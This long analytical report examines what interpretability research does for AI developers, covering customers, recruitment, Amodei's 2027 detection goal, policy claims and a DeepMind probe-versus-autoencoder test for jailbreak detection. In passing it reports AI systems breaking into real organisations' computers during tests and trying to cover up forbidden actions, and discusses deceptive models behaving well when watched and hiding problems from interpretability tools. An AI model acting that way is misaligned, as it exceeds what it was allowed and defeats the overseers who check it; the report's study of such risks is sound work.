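The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that customers came mostly for reasons other than its reputation for safety research. Golden Gate Claude and the study behind it were in the news in May 2024, but the company took in only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, and its revenue rose sharply over the following year. Hobart's *Understanding Anthropic* (2026) connects the rise with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which became popular at the end of 2025. Revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of that year, then by 132% and 144% in the next two. Hobart thinks an AI developer's brand usually depends on its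 best model, or on which acceptable model is cheapest. He describes Anthropic's early adopters as software engineers at the companies most enthusiastic about AI.

Growth then fell to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi thinks this was mainly because people disliked several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. This fits Hobart's account, but Anthropic also disclosed that quarter that Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests, so some customers may have left because they trusted it less.

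Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they try Claude on their own, like it, and press their employers to adopt it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The same article reports that two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large can test a model themselves before signing a contract, so they have less need to judge it by its maker's reputation. Reputation may matter more to the thousands of smaller customers. Toyo Keizai reports that over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and many of them probably can't evaluate a model thoroughly.

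Some customers want safeguards to interrupt them less. When Anthropic released new models at the start of September, it advertised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which was warning users that safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Fewer false alarms benefit everyone, so Anthropic had not necessarily become less careful. But a company that believed its customers were paying for caution would be unlikely to advertise this way.

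The general public is more sympathetic. Delaney and colleagues cite 2023 surveys in which majorities worried about AI's risks and supported efforts to make it safer. However, people who tell pollsters they want safe AI may still choose a chatbot for how well it does tasks such as writing emails.

### From a good name to a good paper

Even if a reputation for safety brings Anthropic customers or investors, interpretability papers may not be the reason, because Anthropic has done many other things that could have produced that reputation. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a draft bill it shared with Congress, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and Amodei replied with a list. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list includes support for the Californian safety law SB 53, strict filtering of biological questions, a delayed model release, a refusal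 to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the Pentagon. It also includes the company's "extensive reports and cards", but does not list interpretability research separately.

A better test would be to take business buyers choosing between equally good models, tell half of them about one developer's interpretability research, and see whether they choose differently from the other half. Comparing real companies is much less informative because Google DeepMind and OpenAI also publish interpretability research, and their models, prices and sales staff differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter more to most buyers.

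Interpretability probably affects a developer's reputation most directly after something has gone wrong. Lindsey explains that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, creating a growing need for investigation and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". His team has put a lot of work into such investigations. When the public wants to know why a model misbehaved, a badly set up test is a much better answer for business than a model with bad aims, because the company can fix the test, while bad aims leave customers wondering what else the model might do.

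One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. He said the company later walked the letter back. Examining the model's internals carefully could correct a convenient first explanation or make it more convincing. Because the company employs the investigators, outsiders have reason to ask for the evidence in either case.

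### What the reputation costs

Interpretability research uses people and computing power that a developer could use to build better products. Both are scarce, but the research needn't take much of either. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a hypothetical interpretability team of fifty would be less than 1% of its staff. The Tech Portal reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. An interpretability project that used $100 million of computing would spend about one seven-hundredth of that $69.8 billion. The real loss could be larger if the researchers are unusually talented, or smaller if their findings improve the models.

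A company that hires people because they worry about AI also has to accept what they say in public. Shortly before the share sale, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported this along with a similar warning from his colleague Samuel Marks, who was speaking in a personal capacity. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low. The sale still broke records, although nobody can know how his remarks affected the share price.

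Political hostility has been the most visible drawback. Anthropic refuses to let customers use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and says in its prospectus that this has cost it revenue. After the company took that position publicly in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk to national security". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that officials also suggested that they could make Anthropic drop the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

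The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what customers may do with Claude, and it would have been the same if Anthropic had never published interpretability research. A developer can publish such research without turning away a customer or contradicting a president. Publishing is therefore one of the easier ways to build a reputation for safety, which makes it weaker evidence of commitment than refusing a contract.

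## Does interpretability research attract recruits?

Engineers and scientists may notice interpretability papers even if customers don't. Delaney and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that companies with better reputations for safety would probably find it easier to attract the best staff. In its prospectus, Anthropic described itself as "highly dependent" on its founders, senior managers and "key technical employees", and warned that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that the company also told investors that competition for qualified staff was exceptionally intense. This evidence doesn't show what attracts recruits, and the key technical employees could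 just as easily be those who train Claude as those who study it.

### Why the work might appeal

Interpretability results are unusually easy to show to people outside the company. A physics student who has never trained a language model can understand a diagram with "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" and argue about whether it's right. Segerie noticed that the field appealed to his students and, as a critic of it, had no reason to exaggerate this, though it is only one teacher's impression.

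Around July 2023, members of Anthropic's interpretability team were advertising for colleagues on Twitter. One had switched from astronomy about a year earlier and wrote a thread about the change. Another researcher announced a break from a PhD to join the team full time. The job clearly appealed to that researcher, but the colleagues or the salary may have mattered more than the papers. Physicists were common throughout Anthropic, including three of its seven founders, so a scientist who joined the interpretability team may have come through friends at the company.

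Private access to a developer's models probably appeals most to people who want to know why a particular commercial model misbehaved, or whether a method still works at the largest scale. Someone who wants to look inside Claude has to work at Anthropic or with it, and few universities could pay for the computing needed to study a large commercial model. But Delaney and colleagues suggested that universities might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and the results make good academic papers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was written by researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and independent groups such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI. Even in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tested their steering methods on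 open models.

Anthropic's job notices emphasise safety. In one notice for its interpretability team, copied on a job board, Anthropic asks readers whether seeing what language models can do makes them wonder "How do these things work? How can we trust them?" It then says it believes that understanding a model's mechanisms is "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". In another, it invites researchers to work on the interpretability of neural networks "to make them safe". The notices are good evidence of what Anthropic expects applicants to care about, but much weaker evidence of why anyone applied.

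Published research is also used to attract applicants. The first notice refers those who don't know the field to an introductory essay and to *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, which Chris Olah and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Olah later became one of Anthropic's founders, and Amodei credits him as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. One of the team's 2023 recruitment posts praised him as a mentor and manager. If applicants mainly want to work with Olah, a rival developer could publish equally good papers and still not attract them, and Anthropic could lose much of the benefit if he left.

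### The 2023 argument about publishing

In April 2023, people worried about AI risk debated a forum post called *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* The main worry was that findings about how models work would advance capabilities faster than safety. The post recommends showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. It mentions hiring mostly from the applicant's point of view, advising newcomers to publish because that is the most obvious way to get an organisation to notice them. It also counts publishing as movement building, since papers at machine-learning conferences may interest people who had never heard of the field.

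The claim that publishing helps the employer comes up in passing in the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help colleagues build more capable models. Another said this would be surprising if it meant technical insights, as opposed to helping "by making it easier to recruit people". Nobody followed this up. But the team could help the rest of the company by attracting recruits, even if it discovered nothing that improves Claude, because good engineers might want to work at a place that has such a team.

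The commenters also disagreed about Olah. One argued that a person trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible would want to hire him, because so many machine-learning courses used his work. Another replied that courses used it because it was interesting and well presented, and doubted that it made anyone a better engineer. They discussed betting on whether any of his interpretability pieces would be among the ten works that good engineers most often recommended. The second commenter offered even odds that none would, but the first wanted two to one. Who was right matters little for recruiting, because interesting, well-presented work can attract applicants even if it teaches them nothing about engineering.

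An academic at the University of Melbourne wanted the field to recruit university researchers and their students aggressively, and expected colleagues who published ordinary machine-learning papers to switch if interpretability seemed interesting or likely to bring them status. A sceptic told another defender of publishing that attention-grabbing papers also inspire people to build better model architectures, and preferred workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. A companion post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argued that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed. Several people on both sides assumed that publishing attracts people, and argued about which people it attracts. They were mostly discussing recruitment to the whole field, however, and a paper can draw students into interpretability without drawing them to the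 company that published it.

### Two views of the same hire

If a physicist joins Anthropic because she admired its circuit-tracing papers, then on the favourable view, safety research has gained someone who might otherwise have joined a hedge fund or worked on making chatbots more capable. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* includes a version of this argument, which is that excitement about interpretability could draw some researchers away from ordinary capabilities work.

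She may also gain a little formal power. Anthropic is creating a class of shares that gives employees votes on limited matters. According to thezvi, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Staff who care about the company's mission could use that power to defend it, but they could also overrule a trust that Anthropic set up to keep the company focused on its public-benefit purpose.

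On the unfavourable view, the physicist helps Anthropic mainly by making the company look more admirable to everyone else it wants to hire. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An engineer uneasy about speeding that up may feel better doing it at a company that also studies what goes on inside its models. He would not be counted as an interpretability hire, so a count of those hires could badly understate the research's effect on recruitment.

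Some people hired for interpretability may move to teams that build more capable models. Whether this is bad on balance depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose interpretability papers bring a hundred people to a developer, and twenty of them later switch to capabilities work. If thirty of the hundred would have done capabilities work elsewhere, the papers have reduced the number of people doing it by ten. If only five would have, the papers have increased it by fifteen.

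High pay makes it harder to tell why people join. Free Press Journal, citing Fortune, gives base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineering roles at Anthropic, and says the share listing could make hundreds of employees millionaires. Amodei has reportedly worried that such sums could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One person who described the process anonymously online said they would not be happy, but the account is unverified. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but most candidates who want the job can guess the expected answer.

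### Where recruits go next

The careers of people who stayed in the field are the easiest to follow. Cammarata left OpenAI and now studies neurons at Goodfire. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team maintains an overview of the research, according to the company's job notice. Neither example supports the worry that recruits end up building stronger models, but they are poor evidence against it. A researcher who moves to model training may stop publishing, and outsiders see only that a name is missing from the next paper. A few anecdotes about people who remain visible are not enough to estimate how often such moves happen.

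Researchers can also help make models more capable without changing jobs. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* mentions two papers on model improvements, whose authors confirmed that a core motivation had been Anthropic's work on "induction heads", which are parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A record of who moved to which team would not include this kind of influence.

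Fellowships could provide better evidence about newcomers. Programmes such as MATS, which trains people for AI safety research, and Anthropic's own fellowship could report the number of applications per interpretability place. This would measure the field's appeal better than the share of participants who choose interpretability, because a programme with many interpretability mentors will produce many interpretability fellows whatever applicants prefer. The programmes could also check where fellows were working two years later, and on what. If interpretability fellows joined frontier developers more often than fellows who had studied other safety topics, and then left safety work more often, that would support the unfavourable view. If they mostly stayed in safety, that would support the favourable one.

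Anthropic could also answer much of the question from its own records. In October 2026 it published a study of employment at the company. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study drew on internal employment records, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees. To study productivity, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They could also compare interpretability hires with people with similar skills who joined other teams, and record what each person was working on one, two and three years later. The interpretability group might be small, so a handful of departures could change the result a lot.

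Application figures would help show whether the papers attract anyone. Anthropic could compare applications to its interpretability team with applications to other teams in the weeks before and after a major paper. A rise for interpretability alone would suggest that the paper was responsible, while a rise across all teams could easily come from a new model or news about the share price. An anonymous survey of people who turned down equally well-paid jobs elsewhere would be more informative, especially if it asked about the papers without hinting at the answer.

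However, more applications need not mean more young researchers. Financial Express reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and that around a third of the machine-learning managers in the company's survey were hiring less because of AI. A student who discovers interpretability through one of Anthropic's papers may well want to work there but find few jobs for beginners.

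## What have company leaders promised, and what has come of it?

Anthropic says in its job notices that understanding a model's mechanisms is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe, but it doesn't say there when that might happen. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is about to begin. No other leader of a frontier developer seems to have promised anything so specific about interpretability.

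### From "someday" to a date

Amodei was much vaguer in July 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted AI's risks by how soon they would arrive. He connected interpretability with the most distant ones, such as highly autonomous systems escaping control. He said Anthropic had designed the work to "someday help" with them, and gave no reason to think it was close to working. He was more worried about biological weapons, where he expected serious danger within two or three years. He described adversarial testing, safety training and systems for catching abusive users as protections against them.

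In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team with the goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The plan included automated interpretability, in which one model would search the internals of another for signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. The company said it might not succeed, but it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

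OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after forming it and more than three years before its July 2027 deadline. Both of the team's leaders had already resigned, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI went on publishing interpretability research, including a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

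On 30 May 2024, nine days after Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an interviewer at a United Nations conference in Geneva asked Sam Altman how well OpenAI understood its own models. Altman said the company certainly had not solved interpretability. The interviewer then asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models, and Altman replied that people generally considered the existing ones safe and robust. His candid admission was easy to make because he didn't think OpenAI had to understand its models before they could be safe.

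Google DeepMind has promised less. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and said it hoped outside researchers would use them to develop better safeguards against problems such as deception. It set no date. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, its researchers said interpretability could strengthen other safeguards.

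In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Amodei gave both the 2027 goal and a longer timescale for an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability getting there within 5 to 10 years on its current trajectory, or between 2030 and 2035. He didn't explain how the two goals differ, but if he meant both seriously, the 2027 goal must be for something easier, perhaps finding most problems in the models of that time.

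He also admitted that Anthropic had far to go. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were perhaps 3% of the total.

People who repeated these estimates were less careful. Gülen (2025) described the goal accurately in the text, but the title, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, overstated it, because decoding AI is a much bigger undertaking than detecting most of its problems. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* attributed the estimate of 5 to 10 years to "AI companies", although it cited only Amodei for this.

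Amodei also made a commercial promise, writing that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions. He told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. Though strange for a safety researcher, the argument makes sense for a chief executive who wants rivals to copy him. Because he said openly that the research should be good for business, it is hard to accuse him of hiding that motive.

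### The 2026 essays

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). By then he was recommending interpretability as one of several defences against models that act on their own. He also wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on such risks, and that he saw no solution except legislation.

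In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four areas he said would benefit: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

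*Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post written with Claude's help, reports that Amodei compared interpretability in that essay to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. He said that the methods don't always give a clear answer and that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models. He thought a focused effort could improve this a great deal in one or two years.

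One or two years from September 2026 is September 2027 to September 2028, and "improve a great deal" is a weaker outcome than reliably detecting most problems. So over seventeen months, Amodei's hopes had become more modest and their date had moved later. He did not present this as a revision of the 2027 goal, at least in Vonk's account.

### What the companies asked governments for

In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Senate for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development". He also wanted public funding for research on measuring what AI systems can do, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the process. Interpretability was a separate project that might help later, and he did not offer it as a substitute for regulation on the grounds that Anthropic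 would soon be able to inspect its own models.

By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to require "AI MRI" scans, because nobody knew what such a law should tell companies to do. Anthropic had already suggested disclosure rules in its response to a California task force on frontier models. Amodei's objection to mandatory scans was sound, but he expected disclosure to show "who is behaving more responsibly", and Anthropic could expect to do well in that comparison because it had one of the largest interpretability programmes.

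In June 2026, Amodei explained Anthropic's preference for disclosure in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He said a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach at that time. It's reasonable to change one's mind about this, but the essay does not mention that he had asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023.

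In the same essay, he again asked for binding rules. Under these rules, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. By November, Amodei had set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but none of the principles is about interpretability.

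OpenAI's Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. In March 2025, when the Trump administration invited advice on its AI plans, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Google also wanted federal rules to override state rules for frontier models, and both companies asked for copyright law that would let them train on published work. Interpretability was not a main request in either submission, so neither company was offering it in exchange for lighter regulation.

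This record is evidence against the suspicion that developers promote interpretability to avoid binding rules. Anthropic relied on interpretability most in spring 2025, when it was asking for light rules, but even then it wanted mandatory disclosure. When Anthropic later asked for stricter rules, Amodei didn't suggest that progress in interpretability had made them unnecessary. How governments used the idea is a separate question, because officials can draw conclusions that no company asked them to draw.

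### Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a month before Amodei announced the 2027 goal, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of the method both companies had invested in most heavily. The task was to recognise when a user's message had a harmful purpose. The hardest part involved jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. These differed from the training examples, because a useful monitor has to catch attacks its makers haven't seen.

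The team compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes, which use all the activations in a layer.

- The ordinary probe was almost perfect, on the jailbreaks as well as on familiar kinds of message.
- A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature failed even on its training examples.
- With about 20 features, a probe learned the training examples and coped with new messages of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the jailbreaks.
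- Training autoencoders specifically on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse on the jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

The comparison suited probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding the unexpected, and the team did find them fairly helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. But detecting harmful requests is the sort of job a safety team actually needs done, and the cheaper and older method did it better. Google DeepMind's team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested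 in them. (It did not abandon them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second, larger Gemma Scope.)

### Nanda's argument

Nanda, who leads that team, published a more general argument shortly after *The Urgency of Interpretability* appeared. Writing in a personal capacity, he disputed a belief he once held, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The case for this belief is that a clever deceptive model can behave perfectly whenever someone is watching, so its behaviour proves little, but faking its internal computations ought to be much harder. Anyone who wants to know whether it is deceptive would therefore have to look inside.

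Nanda agreed that behaviour is unreliable evidence, but thought people were judging interpretability more leniently. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't easily tell how much of it they have understood. Models also seem to contain many messy special cases alongside the clean structures that appear in papers. An advanced model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

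Nanda's most important point is that if researchers find no mechanism for deception, the model may be honest or they may have missed it. He asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of the model to tell the difference. Finding such a mechanism would be informative, and he was fairly optimistic about using interpretability to look for one.

He concluded that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would give high reliability against superintelligence without a breakthrough. By high reliability he tentatively meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wanted companies to use both, because a probe that takes little compute and catches some of what other tests miss is worth having. Interpretability can also suggest explanations for odd behaviour, which people can then check in other ways. He wasn't very confident in his pessimism, since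 it depends on predicting how research will go, and he thought that large numbers of AI researchers might change the outlook.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Amodei's essay. Amodei described interpretability as one tool among several and never claimed it was the only reliable way to detect deception, and Nanda corrected his post to say so. But people mostly want a scan to confirm that nothing is wrong, so Nanda's point about negative findings is a serious problem for the "brain scan" Amodei hoped for.

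### The practical turn and an objection

In December 2025, Nanda's team said that over the previous year it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, it would pick a problem that mattered for safety, choose a task on which it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first, whether or not that method involved looking inside the model. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities a year later described a similar move toward work that could help soon.

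One critic argued that this approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of time and computing power before researchers learn anything. If colleagues then judge the work by whether it improves a safety measure, it will often lose to simpler methods that don't require this work. Projects that would have taught people how models work will end because they didn't raise a score. The critic wanted researchers to commit to either understanding the model or improving the measure, and to be honest about which they were doing.

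This is a fair warning about basic science, which often has no practical use for years, but it is less persuasive as a defence of what companies say in public. A developer that tells customers, recruits or senators that interpretability makes AI safer is making a claim about results, and the kind of comparison Casper wanted is the right way to check it. A developer that wants to be judged on understanding alone could accurately describe the work as basic science that may or may not help with safety, though that would probably impress fewer people.

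### The 2027 goal at the end of 2026

"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year or by the end. If it means the start, Anthropic has missed the goal. It has not announced that interpretability reliably detects most model problems, and its chief executive said in September that people understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. If it means the end, Anthropic has a year left, but success still looks unlikely because its team would have to progress much faster than it has since April 2025. The research could speed up, especially with Claude doing more of it, and a team that investigates misbehaviour may be better placed to detect problems than one trying to understand everything.

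The wording makes a firm verdict difficult, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has and so nobody can tell whether a method finds most of them. Researchers usually get around this by planting problems themselves. Amodei described an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other groups tried to identify it. Multiple groups succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But one flaw can't provide a detection rate, and a group that also used other methods might have succeeded without looking inside the model.

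A proper test would need many hidden flaws of different kinds, auditors who didn't know what the flaws were, and a comparison group of auditors without interpretability tools. With only 20 flaws, finding 14 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88% for the true detection rate, which wouldn't rule out that the method misses most problems. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

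In a footnote, Amodei recommended treating interpretability like a hidden exam and being very hesitant to train models directly on its results. Such training might teach a model to hide problems from interpretability tools without fixing them. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model whether Anthropic has followed this advice.

In 2025 Amodei also doubted that companies would ever slow down to address risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just about change that, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. Seventeen months later he was calling for a slowdown himself. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. This evidence came from observing what AI systems did,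 not from interpretability.

### Which promises can anyone check?

| Statement | Deadline | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: interpretability is meant to "someday help" with long-term risks | None | Nothing |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its secured computing power for superalignment | 2027 | OpenAI's own records |
| Amodei, 2025: interpretability can reliably detect most model problems | "By 2027" | A blind test with many planted flaws |
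| Amodei, 2025: a reliable "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 | A similar test on very advanced models |
| Amodei, 2025: Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability | None | Evidence that it never tried |
| Amodei, 2026: understanding could improve a great deal with focused effort | 2027 to 2028 | Nothing, unless somebody agrees on a measure |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: outside evaluators with employee-like access | None for OpenAI; Anthropic says it has begun | Evaluators who report that they lack access |

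Some of Amodei's strongest statements don't commit Anthropic to anything. In 2025 he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how the most powerful systems work. Researchers already understood a few things about them, so humanity was not totally ignorant, and no future release could break that standard. He also said he was very concerned about deploying such systems without better interpretability, but he didn't say that Anthropic would refuse to deploy them. The vagueness isn't necessarily dishonest, because scientists usually can't promise discoveries or reliably predict when they will make them.

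Promises about resources and access, which a company controls, are the easiest to check. OpenAI could have given its team the promised computing power whether or not the research succeeded. Anthropic can give an evaluator a desk and a laptop without first understanding its models. It committed to doing so in September, and Amodei said in November that the work had begun. Altman promised to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but made no commitment, saying that the details needed working through.

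Vonk points out that Anthropic chooses its evaluators, writes their contract and can remove commercially sensitive material from what they publish. The company has said it won't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Even so, evaluators inside the company could run the blind test that the 2027 goal requires and publish how many of the planted flaws Anthropic's interpretability tools found.

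## How have interpretability claims entered policy?

In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed new AI regulation, told the US president that the industry had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that people can't explain how a model reaches its outputs. The firm made the same claim to the British Parliament and the US Senate.

### Three versions of one sentence

After President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, Andreessen Horowitz and a group of co-signers responded with an open letter. It was public by 3 November, when McNamara (2023) announced in *Open Source AI* that he had signed it. The signers worried that the order's broad definitions would hold back open-source AI, which here means models that anyone can download and modify. They noted that safety advocates often bring up the black-box problem, but wrote that "recent advancements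 in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

The firm sent the same sentence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, but the date of that submission is uncertain. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's official page, gives a deadline of 5 September 2023, which would put the submission before the letter to Biden. However, If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes the British statement as the later of the two, so the committee may have accepted it after the deadline. The submission had arrived by 29 January 2024, when the committee sent the printers a report that cited it.

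The third version went to the Senate on 6 December 2023. Senators were holding bipartisan meetings called AI Insight Forums and asked participants to submit statements of up to five pages beforehand, according to Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. The eighth meeting was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but did not name any of the advances (Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

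Casado's case against regulating open models depended on this sentence. He argued that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read every line and find the flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". This is reasonable for ordinary programs, which programmers write and other programmers can read. Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open language model, but volunteers can't check them for flaws without knowing what they mean, so his comparison with ordinary software mostly fails if the black-box problem is unsolved.

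A better argument for openness doesn't rely on the false claim. In March 2024, civil-society groups wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying open models. Their *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) quotes a paper Casper co-wrote, which found that auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more strongly and "more thoroughly interpret" it. On this argument, outsiders need access because nobody understands the models well enough yet.

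### The retraction

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the firm's claim "massively against the scientific consensus". He said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it went beyond "reasonable misinterpretation".

Casado later conceded that the statement wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the sentence "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". The other signers included the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta. LeCun is unlikely to have believed the statement if he read it closely.

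The retraction seems to have gone no further than social media. In 2024, *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely and a co-author, reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter profile several months after admitting it was false. Neither he nor the firm responded to a request for comment. The campaigners behind the site If Anyone Builds It, who oppose building superhuman AI, knew of no attempt by the firm or any signer to correct the record with either government. They could have missed a private letter, but nobody seems to have claimed that one exists.

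### Did the developers mislead the investors?

Casper suspected that the way Anthropic presented its research had contributed to the firm's claim. The study he was reviewing appeared six months after the letter to Biden, too late to have influenced it. The paper before it is a more likely influence. In October 2023, Anthropic announced that a sparse autoencoder had found interpretable features in a one-layer language model, far smaller than any commercial one. A reader who saw only the excited posts about that paper might well have thought researchers had made a breakthrough.

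That reader would still have had to treat a breakthrough on a toy model as a solution for all models, and Anthropic made no such claim to senators. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, submitted a statement to the same forum on the same day as Casado. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) called mechanistic interpretability "a very difficult problem" but was optimistic that it was tractable. He hoped that it might eventually allow something like a code review, in which auditors would either find the unsafe parts of a model or give "strong guarantees of safety". He said that researchers understood much more about mechanisms such as those behind memorisation and copying than they had a year earlier.

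Kaplan's hopes were ambitious, and a critic could fairly complain that a senator would remember "strong guarantees of safety" better than "eventually". But any senator who read both statements would have learned from a company doing the research that the problem was still open.

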